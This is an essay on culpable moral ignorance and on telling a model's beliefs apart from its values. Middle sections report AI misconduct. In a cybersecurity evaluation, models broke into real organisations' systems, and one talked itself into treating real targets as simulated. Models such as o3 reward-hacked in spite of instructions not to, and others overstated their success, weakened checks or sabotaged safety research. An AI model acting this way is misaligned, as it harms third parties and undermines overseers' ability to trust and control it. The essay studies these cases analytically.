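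Harman expects Rosen to reply that an arrogant man believes other views are not worth his time. Because that belief is false, he neglects those views out of ignorance, and the regress starts again. She calls the result a standoff.

She also thinks FitzPatrick is wrong about how people learn morality, because plenty of businesspeople have heard the arguments on all sides, discussed them seriously and still come to the wrong conclusion. In Harman's version, the businessman is troubled when his own brother calls his practices ruthless, and they talk it over at length. He decides that companies serve everyone best by maximising profit. His inquiry was not negligent. This seems true to life, and it means that good inquiry doesn't guarantee good values. It also limits how many cases fit FitzPatrick's account, which requires a failure of inquiry.

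### Harman's alternative

Even if Rosen accepts all these objections, he could still say that a person is blameless if she acts on a false belief that, if true, would make her act permissible, provided she did not mismanage her beliefs and had no motive for staying ignorant. Harman thinks this excuses far too many people. One of her examples is a man brought up in a Mafia family who kills a shopkeeper for refusing to pay protection money. He has thought about morality as carefully as most people do. He knows that outsiders disagree with him, but believes they have been fooled about their duties.

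On Harman's view, people are morally obligated to believe the moral truths that bear on what they do. The Mafia member is to blame both for believing he may kill the shopkeeper and for killing him, whether or not he earlier failed to inquire. She suggests an explanation based on Nomy Arpaly's view that an act is blameworthy when it comes from caring too little about what is in fact morally significant. Arpaly means caring about the morally significant things themselves, such as other people's suffering (caring *de re*), rather than about doing whatever counts as moral. Harman adds that believing an act is wrong because of the suffering it causes is one way of caring about that suffering. Anne is still excused, because her false moral belief came from an innocent mistake about a powder and reveals no lack of care for Bill.

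Harman thinks someone can be to blame for failing to think of something. In her example, two people smell a gas leak during a blackout, and one of them lights a match to find the way out without realising that the building might explode. She could have realised it, though no step she could have taken would have guaranteed that she did. Harman thinks she may still be to blame. But gas leaks are a familiar danger, while the wrongness of an accepted practice may be much harder to see. The example therefore answers the general objection that people can't be blamed for thoughts that never occurred to them, but it doesn't show that Smith or the slaveholder could have been expected to see what they missed.

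Harman also claims that people who know the non-moral facts of what they are doing often have enough evidence that it is wrong. She says this is controversial and does not defend it. Even if their moral beliefs were reasonable, she would still blame them, and would call them morally unlucky to have grown up in circumstances that made them bad people in some respects. Her case rests mainly on the conviction that people like the Mafia member are blameworthy. Rosen gives up that conviction, so her case will not persuade someone who agrees with him.

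### Asymmetry and parity

Alvarez and Littlejohn defend what they call the asymmetry thesis, that blameless factual ignorance excuses in a way that moral ignorance does not. They imagine an employer, Ayn, who knows exactly how hard she works her staff and what it does to them, but does not see that it is wrong. On Rosen's view, Ayn may be blameless, while an employer who does the same thing believing it is wrong is not. Alvarez and Littlejohn find this perverse because it treats respect for morality's authority as more important than what happens to the workers.

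They also argue that Rosen's standard of fairness would excuse too much. He holds that it is unfair to blame someone for an act if that person blamelessly believes there is no compelling moral reason against it. Suppose the same standard applied to reasoning. A gambler thinks a win on the next spin of the roulette wheel has become much more likely, and sees no compelling reason to doubt it. By that standard, nobody could fault his reasoning, and the same would be true of nearly everyone who sincerely reasons badly. Rosen could say that morality and reasoning differ here, but he would have to explain why.

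Hartford (2019), in *Moral and Factual Ignorance*, disagrees with both sides. She accepts that blame depends on the quality of a person's will, meaning how much concern for others her act expresses, but thinks this account supports parity, the view that moral and factual ignorance excuse for the same reason. Her example is Ned, who never tips in a country where waiters live on tips. In one version he has never heard of the custom, and in the other he knows about it and thinks himself shrewd for keeping the money. Ignorance of the custom excuses Ned because not tipping then need not be inconsiderate. Whether he did enough research matters only as evidence of how much he cared.

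It follows that factual ignorance does not always excuse, even after a decent inquiry. A slaveholder might believe that his slaves do not feel pain as he does. This is a mistake about a non-moral fact, but Hartford thinks he is plausibly to blame if he came to believe it out of self-interest or indifference. It also follows that moral ignorance could excuse in principle. Hartford imagines that Smith's daughters agreed with their father that girls had no business going to college. They would have nothing to gain from this belief and much to lose. She hesitates to blame them, and thinks the belief need not show sinister motives or callous indifference.

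The daughters show that pure moral ignorance can exist without hostility or self-interest. But they still give women's ambitions less weight than men's, and Harman could say that this is caring too little, even if we sympathize with them. Hartford finds that answer too blunt. She also says that properly answering the view that moral ignorance always involves a lack of concern would take another paper. Her claim about why ignorance excuses is therefore better supported than her claim that moral ignorance often meets the condition.

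The disagreement is about blame and doesn't settle whether the daughters' attitude is good. The daughters have an objectionable value, since correcting factual mistakes would not remove their tendency to discount women's ambitions. They deserve sympathy and would be better off without that value.

### Blame, defects and developers

Philosophers developed these accounts of blame with people in mind, and a language model may not meet their conditions. Rosen requires an agent who could knowingly do wrong and who controls what she does. Harman and Hartford require an agent who can care about others or fail to. The discounting model, which opposes admitting women because it gives their interests less weight, does care too little in a thin sense. But it is unclear whether it makes sense to resent a model, and the idea of a stable disposition does not settle that.

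Alvarez and Littlejohn suggest that people who cannot know the relevant moral facts need no excuse, because they are not under the moral obligations in the first place. Extreme abuse, for example, might have destroyed their capacity for moral thinking. Someone could take the same view of language models. That view is less obviously right for a model that can discuss at length why closing a career to a woman harms her, although being able to discuss a harm may not amount to appreciating it.

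Either way, a system can have a defective attitude without being to blame for it. In an example of Rosen's, someone drugs Gus against his will, and the drug makes him violent and destroys his self-control. He then hits an old woman who jostled him on the subway. Rosen says the act is malicious and wrong, but Gus is not responsible for it. Bystanders would still have had good reason to restrain him. Similarly, the medical school has good reason not to follow the discounting model's advice, and the model's developer has good reason to retrain it, whether or not anyone could fairly resent the model.

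Philosophical work on culpable ignorance is useful even if we set blame aside, because each kind of culpable ignorance points to a disposition that may remain after someone supplies the missing fact. A model that thinks there is a 50% chance that women rarely finish the training, but still recommends a permanent ban, is willing to risk other people's careers. A model that could look up the completion records and never does will probably make similar mistakes elsewhere. If a model finds a new reason to dismiss every record that favours women, correcting its figures will achieve very little. An innocently misinformed model has none of these tendencies, so giving it the records should be enough.

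When we trace a person's ignorance to its source, we look for things she did or failed to do earlier. Philosophers call such an act a "benighting act" if it leaves her without a true belief that she will later need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of discarding an operating booklet unread. But when a language model lacks a fact, someone else often committed the benighting act. The developer chose the training corpus and decided whether the model could search for current information, and the user decided what to put in the prompt.

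Ed's case suggests that developers should take ordinary precautions but need not be maximally prudent. Nobody can check every claim in a corpus of billions of documents. But a company that sells a model specifically to advise on admissions, and never checks what the model believes about completion rates, has failed to take an ordinary precaution. If the dean has the true records and leaves them out of the prompt, he shares the responsibility. None of this depends on the model's values. A developer can be responsible for what a model doesn't know even if the model weighs everyone's interests properly, and a fully informed model can still have bad values.

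### Models that mistook real organisations for a test

An AI system can also be ignorant of its own situation. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Each model was doing an exercise in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation partner, Irregular. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which this had happened.

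All three models began with the false belief that their target was simulated. Had it been true, their conduct would have been permissible, since attacking a simulation harms nobody. The belief was also fairly reasonable. The prompt supported it, and Anthropic notes that such exercises commonly include realistic details, so a realistic appearance is not clear evidence that a target is real. The models differed in what they did when better evidence appeared.

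An internal research model assumed for most of its run that the systems it had reached were simulated. It then noticed that one of them belonged to an account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being told to. Anthropic says that even this model went too far before stopping. Still, its decision to stop is roughly what one would expect from an agent like Anne, who puts the spoon down when she learns what is in it.

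In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its intended target, and in all four it continued even after it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. That belief might have justified continuing if it meant the company had agreed to take part, but the model had little reason to hold it. Anthropic says in its general analysis that models which recognised a system as real and kept going did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge. However, its account of the individual runs attributes that reasoning to only two of the four, and for the other two the disclosure describes no false belief that would explain why the model continued.

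Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, in which case, it wrote, its plan would be "NOT okay". This resembles the guilt that FitzPatrick treats as evidence of knowing better, and it counts against the suggestion that the model did not realise such an attack would be wrong. The model then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. It did not recognise the genuine authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the environment. It never reconsidered, and when real automated systems reacted to what it had done, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

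The model had poor reasons for its conclusion, and that conclusion let it finish its task. This looks like Moody-Adams's motivated ignorance, although we can't tell from a single run whether the wish to finish produced the belief. An unfamiliar date might mislead a model whose training text ended earlier, regardless of its goals. But given the stakes, even a moderate chance that the targets were real was a reason to stop, just as Alice's doubt was a reason to leave Bob's coffee alone. Anthropic says that the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed about its environment, and that the company will train models to do better.

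Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of its models' alignment, which is plausible as an account of how they started. It says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs as they happened would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Omitting such checks looks like the surgeon's failure to look at the chart. The company says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. But the misconfiguration does not explain why one model stopped when it saw that its target was real and another carried on. Anthropic also has an interest in a mild reading of events. At the time of the disclosure, it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from the three incidents because they were not a controlled comparison.

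Researchers can look for the same pattern across many runs by sorting them by what the model says about its situation. Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment did this, sorting runs by whether the model had said the scenario was real. If a model mostly behaves harmfully in the runs it calls a test, a false belief about its situation may explain the behaviour. If it behaves just as harmfully in the runs it calls real, that explanation fails. But this method treats every claim to be in a test alike. It would group Mythos 5's run, in which the model had reason to doubt its belief that nothing was real, with runs by models that had never had any reason to doubt that belief.

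## Knowing what matters and being moved by it

A model that advises a medical school to turn women away may not know that women complete the training. It may know this but fail to see that a woman's lost career counts against the policy. Or it may see that the loss counts and recommend the policy anyway. The last fault is indifference, which means recognising a moral consideration but giving it little or no weight in action.

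In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly compares failing to recognise a consideration with failing to notice that one's clothes clash. An indifferent person is more like someone who notices but doesn't care enough about his appearance to own anything besides an orange shirt and purple trousers. Her example of moral blindness is a mother who runs her adult son's life and cannot grasp the idea of paternalism however often people explain it. Her example of indifference is a woman who has promised to return a friend's book and knows that the friend will be upset without it. She cares about her friend, but not enough to walk to the post office when it is freezing outside and she is busy. She feels guilty, and she would not break a more serious promise.

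Arpaly also separates indifference from ill will. Someone who says hurtful things to let off steam is ignoring another person's feelings, while someone who says them because she enjoys causing pain is responding to those feelings in the wrong direction. The same difference could arise in models. A model that gave women's careers no weight would have no reason to exclude women from a school with unlimited places, but a model that counted their disappointment as a benefit would still have one.

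Blindness and indifference are hard to tell apart in practice. Arpaly mentions the familiar question of whether a spouse doesn't see the dust on the floor or doesn't care about it. Often both are true, because people notice less of what they care less about. One sign of how much someone cares about something is how much it takes to stop her from acting on that concern. A model that would close a career to women to save the school a week of paperwork gives women's careers less weight than a model that would do it only to prevent many deaths.

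### Huckleberry Finn

A person can also respond to the right considerations while believing that he is acting wrongly. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a white boy, is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck has never questioned slavery, so he thinks he is robbing Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has done him no harm. He decides to turn Jim in and paddles towards the shore. On the way he meets two men hunting for runaway slaves, who ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck says the man is white, and then blames himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right.

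Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes Huck's dilemma as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. All the reasons Huck can think of favour turning Jim in, and only a feeling holds him back. His resolve weakens when Jim calls him his only friend, and he feels sick when Jim adds that no other white gentleman ever kept a promise to him. Bennett does not count sympathy of this kind as a moral judgement.

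Arpaly gives Huck more credit. On her reading, the time he spends with Jim has led him to see Jim as a person like himself, though he never puts this into words. He even finds himself apologising to Jim, which people in his society would have thought absurd. He can't bring himself to betray Jim because Jim is a person, which is also what would make the betrayal wrong. His good deed would be an accident if he were simply squeamish, she says, but he acts for the right reason without knowing that it is the right reason. He has a kind of *de re* awareness of what matters morally, even though his *de dicto* beliefs about right and wrong are badly mistaken.

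Arpaly contrasts Huck Finn with Joseph Goebbels, whose diaries record moments of compassion for the Nazis' victims. Goebbels regarded these moments as weakness of will and overcame them easily. Arpaly imagines that one evening, when he is tired, he gives in to compassion and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if his reason were the same as Huck's, he would deserve very little credit, because his compassion was shallow and his racism usually overrode it.

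Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Huck is so unaware of what he is doing. When Twain revised the scene for public readings, he added a line in which Huck cannot tell whether he is doing right or wrong, which suggests that Huck is confused rather than acting against a settled judgement. Holton also finds it hard to believe that someone could consistently treat another person as an equal, have plenty of time to think about it and never suspect that there was something good in it. He doesn't claim that this is impossible. Cyclists reliably steer by briefly turning the handlebars the wrong way, without knowing that they do. But that happens too fast to notice, whereas Huck knows that he meant to turn Jim in and then didn't.

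Arpaly has replied that her argument doesn't depend on what Twain meant. That is fair if the question is whether such a person could exist, but Holton is right that the case becomes less convincing as an example of real human psychology. His doubt has less force for language models, because a model that carries no memory between conversations cannot reflect on its conduct in earlier ones. Such a model could learn from old books to say that women should not be doctors, yet give women's hopes full weight whenever it ranked real applications. Anyone who asked only for its opinion would conclude that its values were worse than they are.

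### Whether a moral judgement must motivate

A model that gives correct moral judgements but acts against them is more worrying. Philosophers disagree about whether such judgements can be sincere. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something must have at least some motivation to do it. Externalists think that moral judgements usually motivate people, but only because most people also have a suitable desire, such as a desire to do what is right.

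The dispute often concerns the amoralist, a person who seems to make moral judgements competently but is completely unmoved by them. Externalists say we can easily imagine such a person. Internalists reply that she either doesn't understand moral terms or doesn't mean them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of an unrepentant criminal who, wanting a shorter sentence, tells the judge he knows what he did was "wrong". Internalists call this an "inverted commas" use of the word. Bromwich (2013) notes that internalism has its roots in common-sense morality, but that externalists find their amoralists in ordinary life too.

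Michael Smith argues for internalism from the way people's motives change with their judgements. Suppose Jones regularly joins protests outside an abortion clinic, and Thomson persuades her that abortion is permissible. We would expect Jones to stop going. Internalists can explain this easily, since they think the new judgement brings a new motive. Externalists have to say that Jones wanted all along to do whatever was right. Smith objects that good people care directly about things like justice and the welfare of their families, and that caring only about rightness as such would be a "fetish". Externalists answer that a person can care both about these things and about doing what is right. This seems correct, so Smith's argument does not settle the dispute between internalists and externalists.

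Evidence from brain injuries also has not settled whether people can make sincere moral judgements without being motivated by them. Adina Roskies points to patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, an area at the front of the brain. They reason about morality at a normal level but do not reliably act on their conclusions, and they lack the usual changes in skin conductance when they see emotionally charged images. Roskies thinks these patients make sincere moral judgements without being motivated. Her critics say that the patients may lack moral concepts, may be using moral words only to report what other people consider right or wrong, or may be motivated after all. The two sides disagree about what counts as a moral judgement, and further tests on the patients seem unlikely to resolve that.

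Some internalists have weakened their claim. An aid worker might feel, after twenty years, that she has done enough. She still judges that she ought to help the sick and poor, but the judgement no longer moves her. "Deferred" internalists count this as a real moral judgement because it is connected to earlier ones that did move her. On one version, it is enough that beliefs of that kind motivate people in her community.

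Suppose a model says that cheating is wrong and then cheats. A strict internalist could say that it is only reporting what people call wrong, or that it had some motivation not to cheat but something else outweighed it. An externalist can add that the model may sincerely judge cheating to be wrong and not care. The internalist will say that a model with no motivation at all to avoid cheating lacks the moral belief. They can agree about everything the model does, and that a correct answer to a question about ethics is weak evidence of good values.

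Internalism also applies only to moral judgements. Knowing that a rejected applicant will lose the career she wanted is not a moral judgement, so even a strict internalist can accept that a model might know this and be unmoved by it.

### Whether enough knowledge would produce good values

If knowing what matters were enough to make an agent care about it, a developer could correct bad values by teaching a model more. J. L. Mackie reads Plato as holding that anyone who knows what is good will pursue it, whatever else they want. Hardly any philosophers now accept a claim that strong, but weaker versions are more plausible.

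Ideal-observer theorists such as Roderick Firth (1952) explain what is right in terms of what an observer would approve of if she were fully informed, impartial and able to imagine everyone's situation vividly. Full-information theorists apply a similar idea to a person's own desires. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar, called coherent extrapolated volition, as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that those wants agreed.

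These are theories about what is right or rational, or about what an AI should aim at. They do not directly predict that well-informed agents will be good. But they suggest an argument for that prediction:

1. An agent with full information, after enough careful reflection, would recognise every consideration that matters morally.
2. An agent who recognised those considerations fully and vividly would give each its proper weight.
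3. So an agent with enough knowledge and reflection would have good values.

Ordinary life gives the argument some support. People often become kinder when they learn what their actions do to others, especially when they see it for themselves. A father who thinks his daughter's ambitions matter less than his son's may have known for years that she wanted to be a doctor, and may change his mind only when he sees how she reacts to being refused. He already knew what she wanted, but now he can't avoid thinking about it.

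Another version of the argument is specific to language models. *Dialogue* is an exchange about whether there is a natural concept of goodness that intelligent systems tend to discover. In it, a researcher known as Davidad argues that recent models have grasped such a concept. He accepts that a system can in principle be strategically capable without being moral, but he thinks that the most efficient way to become capable involves learning almost all human concepts and making them more coherent, and that this makes it much easier to get a model to behave well. His interlocutor denies that anyone, human or machine, has found such a concept, and says that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. Davidad agrees that models still often try to deceive their users. He also says that talking to models helped restore his confidence in the idea, which is a reason for caution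 because a model could learn to speak persuasively about goodness without acting on it.

The best-known case against the argument is Nick Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be extremely good at these and have making paperclips as its only final goal. It could know that its plans would cause suffering, and even use this knowledge to predict who would try to stop it. Premise 2 would then be false, because the system would recognise the suffering but give it no weight. The thesis is also compatible with internalism. If fully grasping moral facts always motivated a system, Bostrom could reject premise 1 instead, because a system might plan brilliantly but lack an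 ability needed to grasp those facts fully.

Sharon Street's objection is more radical. In 2009 she argued that a character invented by Derek Parfit is coherent. This man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain next Wednesday, even though he knows exactly how much the agony will hurt. Street calls such people ideally coherent eccentrics. Another is a Caligula who wants above all to torture others and has no beliefs or other values that conflict with this. She thinks that what an agent has reason to do depends on what that agent values to begin with. If so, Caligula need not have missed any fact or made any error in reasoning. Street rejects premise 1 because she denies that anything matters independently of what agents value.

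Philosophers have questioned whether the man in Parfit's example is coherent. Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a reading on which the man's preferences change at midnight, so that when Tuesday comes he regrets having scheduled the agony. On that reading his earlier and later selves want incompatible things, which complicates the case. One could also call his exception for Tuesdays arbitrary. But neither objection applies to Caligula, who wants the same thing every day and makes no arbitrary exceptions.

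The case against the argument seems stronger, at least as a point about what is possible. An ideal observer is impartial by definition, and impartiality is not information. Without it, the theory would allow a fully informed observer to care only about herself. Brandt did not build impartiality into his test for rational desires, so a selfish or cruel desire might pass it. Coherent extrapolated volition begins with human beings, most of whom already care about other people to some extent. Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to become good just by becoming intelligent, so his proposal is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

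None of this refutes Davidad's claim about language models, which start from human writing rather than an arbitrary goal. More knowledge may well improve the values of a system that already gives other people's interests some weight. How much weight current models give those interests is an empirical question.

### Models that state a norm and break it

Much of the evidence comes from reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting how its work is scored instead of doing the task. Early cases were easy to blame on ignorance, since a program that drove a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game had no concept of a race. Ignorance is harder to blame when current language models do this, because they can explain what their users want and why cheating would be wrong.

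METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a mathematical operation. Instead, o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scoring system had already computed. The code also interfered with the measurement of its running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

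That result leaves open the possibility that o3 hadn't thought about the user's intention until METR asked. In another experiment, METR stated the norm in advance. It added different instructions to the prompt for a programming task and ran the model 20 times with each. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
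|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the code will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

A difference of 10 percentage points is only two runs, which is too few to conclude that any of the instructions made reward hacking more or less common. But o3 usually reward-hacked even when the prompt told it not to. Human testers had a financial incentive to score highly on METR's tasks, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

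This looks like indifference to what the user wants, but there are other explanations. The model might treat the task as a game in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge. If it believed the user would welcome this, its mistake would be factual. METR found that on some tasks o3 reliably said its exploits were in line with the user's intentions, but such a belief does not fit the task on which it answered "no" ten times. METR also acknowledges that the Alzheimer's story was contrived and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real. The rate of cheating also varied. METR detected reward hacking in 0.7 percent of runs across one large collection of tasks, but in every run of one task outside that collection.

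The problem persists in more recent models. In a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero reports that in METR's tests from February and March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward-hack in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. He also cites findings that models sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat while referring to those instructions in their reasoning. These references are better evidence that a model recognizes the norm than an answer it gives afterwards, because they come before it acts.

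But in a 2026 benchmark that Rogero also cites, Kunvar Thaman found that 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Thaman thinks this suggests that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. In those cases the model may misunderstand what the task allows, or it may have found a convenient reason to think the exploit is allowed. Both differ from seeing that the user would object and going ahead anyway.

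An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research tested more directly how much weight a model gives to what humans want. The researchers trained o3 on assumptions about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program rewarded. According to Rogero, when human instructions conflicted with the grader, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. Since the researchers had supplied the relevant beliefs, ignorance of what the humans wanted is a less likely explanation.

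If greater ability reliably brought better values, more capable models should cheat less. Rogero reports mixed results. One study found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for GPT models. Another found the same, except for Claude models, and a third found that more capable models cheated less. This kind of cheating, called reward hacking, is too narrow a fault to settle the argument about knowledge and values, but these results don't show that greater ability is enough to prevent it.

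These models may also not have a single attitude towards cheating. METR suggests that its tasks are more like the settings where developers train models to get high scores than those where they train models to follow instructions. One kind of training might then teach a model to say that cheating is wrong, while another teaches it to cheat, with little connection between the two. A 2025 Anthropic study fits this explanation. In it, a model that had learned to reward-hack also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

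If the two dispositions are poorly connected, it is misleading to say that the model knows cheating is wrong and doesn't care, because that implies it weighed the matter. The small effect of METR's instructions is some evidence for a poor connection. When a model cites an instruction in its reasoning and then breaks it, the connection must be somewhat closer, unless the written reasoning has little influence on what the model does next. One test is to look for the change we expect in Jones when she changes her mind about abortion. If convincing a model that a shortcut is unacceptable doesn't affect whether it takes the shortcut, its moral statements are not guiding its conduct.

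A model's conduct can do harm even if the connection between what it knows and what it does is poor. A model that steadily gives its users' wishes little weight in programming tasks has an objectionable value in that setting, even if it is considerate in conversation. But the fault may be narrower than general indifference. A generally indifferent model would neglect people's interests in all kinds of work, while a model that is considerate only in some settings would neglect them mainly where the work resembles its scored training. The research organisation Transluce studied real users' sessions and found that coding models overstated their success and weakened checks on their work, with severe cases in nearly 2 percent of sessions. The problem extends beyond tests, though this evidence comes only from programming. A dean who wants to know how a model will treat female applicants should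 have it rank some applications, because its answer to a question about fairness may reflect a different part of its training.

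## Why choices alone do not separate beliefs from values

Two models can give a medical school the same advice for different reasons. Let *p* be the probability a model gives to a woman completing the training, and let *w* be the weight it gives to her interests, relative to 1 for a man's. Suppose the model recommends admitting her if *p* × *w* is above 0.3, which represents the value of using the place in some other way.

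The misinformed model believes that one woman in five finishes, and it gives the applicant's interests full weight, so its score is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The discounting model correctly believes that four in five finish but gives the applicant's interests a quarter of the proper weight, so its score is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Both advise against admission by the same margin. A mixed model, with *p* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.5, has both faults in a milder form and also scores 0.2. The school then shows all three models its records, and each comes to believe that *p* is 0.8.

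| Model | *p* before | *w* | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Discounting | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mixed | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The misinformed model now recommends admission, and the discounting model still does not. The mixed model also recommends admission, although it still gives a woman's interests half their proper weight. A dean who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the mixed model's only fault had been ignorance.

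He could find the other fault by raising the threshold. If more people compete for places, so that admitting someone has to be worth 0.5, a model that gives women full weight still recommends admission (0.8), but the mixed model does not (0.4). With *p* fixed at 0.8, the weight a model gives women is the threshold at which its answer changes, divided by 0.8. The mixed model's answer changes at 0.4, so its weight is 0.5.

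The dean would have learned nothing from an easy case, since at a threshold of 0.1 all three models say yes both before and after they see the records. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) similarly finds that the more uncertain people's yes-or-no decisions are, the easier it is to work out how they trade one kind of mistake against another.

Economists face the same problem when they study employers. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "isodiscrimination curve" for the set of beliefs and preferences that produce the same level of discrimination. All three models start on the curve *p* × *w* = 0.2. Bohren and colleagues also reviewed economics papers on discrimination published between 1990 and 2018. About 62 percent distinguished prejudice from beliefs about a group's average productivity, but fewer than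 7 percent allowed for false beliefs in their analysis, so the rest risked mistaking ignorance for prejudice.

Collecting more letters of advice would not help the dean if both models would have written the same ones. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof of the general point. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same record but have different best actions. For the dean, the best action might be to supply the completion figures in one world and to ask the developer to retrain the model in the other. Any method that uses only the record behaves the same way in both worlds, so its probabilities of choosing correctly in the two worlds add up to at most one. It is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of them, however long the record is.

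### When the value of an outcome depends on the facts

Inferring a model's beliefs from its bets requires assuming that the prize is worth the same to it whether or not the event happens. Under that assumption, someone who accepts an even bet that a woman will finish the training seems to think she is at least as likely to finish as not. But a person who buys fire insurance is in effect betting, at poor odds, that her house will burn down. This doesn't show that she expects a fire, because the money would be worth far more to her if there were one.

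Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane examined this difficulty in 1990. Let *s* be a possible state of the world, such as one in which a particular applicant would finish, and let *p*(*s*) be the probability an agent gives it. Let *u*(*x*, *s*) be how much the agent values the result of act *x* in that state. The agent ranks acts by expected utility, the sum over all states of *p*(*s*) · *u*(*x*, *s*). Now take any other probabilities *q*(*s*) and define new utilities

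*v*(*x*, *s*) = *u*(*x*, *s*) · *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*).

When we multiply *v* by *q*, the *q* cancels:

Σ *q*(*s*) · *v*(*x*, *s*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*x*, *s*).

An agent with beliefs *q* and utilities *v* assigns every act the same expected utility as an agent with beliefs *p* and utilities *u*, so the two agents rank all acts identically. Both *p* and *q* must be positive on the same states. If *q* were zero where *p* was positive, the formula would divide by zero. If *p* were zero where *q* was positive, *v* would be zero there, so the agent with beliefs *q* would think the state possible but not care what happened in it.

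Suppose the misinformed model values admitting a woman at 1 if she would finish and 0 if she would not, and values refusing her at 0.3 either way. If we change its probability that she would finish from 0.2 to 0.8, the new value of admitting a woman who would finish is 1 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which is the discounting model's weight. The value of refusing her must also change, to 0.075 if she would have finished and 1.2 if she would have dropped out, which still averages 0.3 under the new probabilities.

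Those last two values look contrived. We could rule out the reinterpretation by assuming that the place is worth the same to someone else regardless of what the rejected woman would have done. This seems reasonable, but it is an assumption about the agent's values that does not come from its choices.

The reinterpretation can also still fit the model's choices after new evidence. Suppose both agents learn something about the applicant that is 16 times as likely if she would finish as if she would drop out, and both update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. The misinformed model's probability that she would finish rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and it recommends admission. The reinterpreted agent's probability rises from 0.8 to over 0.98, and given its strange values, it also recommends admission. The evidence multiplies the same terms in both sums, so the two rankings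 still match.

The agents would choose differently if both ended up at the same probability. At a probability of 0.8, both value refusal at 0.3, but the misinformed model values admission at 0.8 and the reinterpreted agent values it at 0.2. The table of three models therefore holds only if the records bring every model to the same belief and do not change its values.

### Agents that may be irrational

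Each of these agents chooses whatever is best given its own beliefs and values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming this. They describe an agent by its reward function, which specifies what it wants, and its planner, which turns those wants into a policy (a rule for what to do in every situation). False beliefs, biases and forgetfulness are all part of the planner. They suppose the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add nothing.

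Any reward function fits any policy, because one can always define a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. This is hardly surprising when there are no restrictions on the planner. The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, and Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this does not help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any that fit:

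- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the same policy whatever the reward function is.
- The agent wants only to do exactly what it does, and it plans perfectly.
- The agent wants to do anything except what it does, and it always picks the option it likes least.

A sensible explanation cannot be much shorter than the absurd ones, because it must contain enough information to generate the policy, and a program that has the policy needs only a few more lines to become any of the absurd explanations. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also takes very little code, so every explanation on which a model favours women's interests has a counterpart of nearly the same length on which the model opposes them and systematically acts against its own wishes.

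Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations of human behaviour are longer than the absurd ones, because sensible explanations must specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Their support for this is qualitative, and includes the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity gives no reason to choose a sensible explanation unless it is shorter than the absurd ones.

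The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in some languages the sensible explanation would be the shortest. They argue that such a language would have to be odd, with simple operations like reversing a sign taking long programs to express. Anyone who chose a language because it gave the right answer would also be building an assumption about the agent into it.

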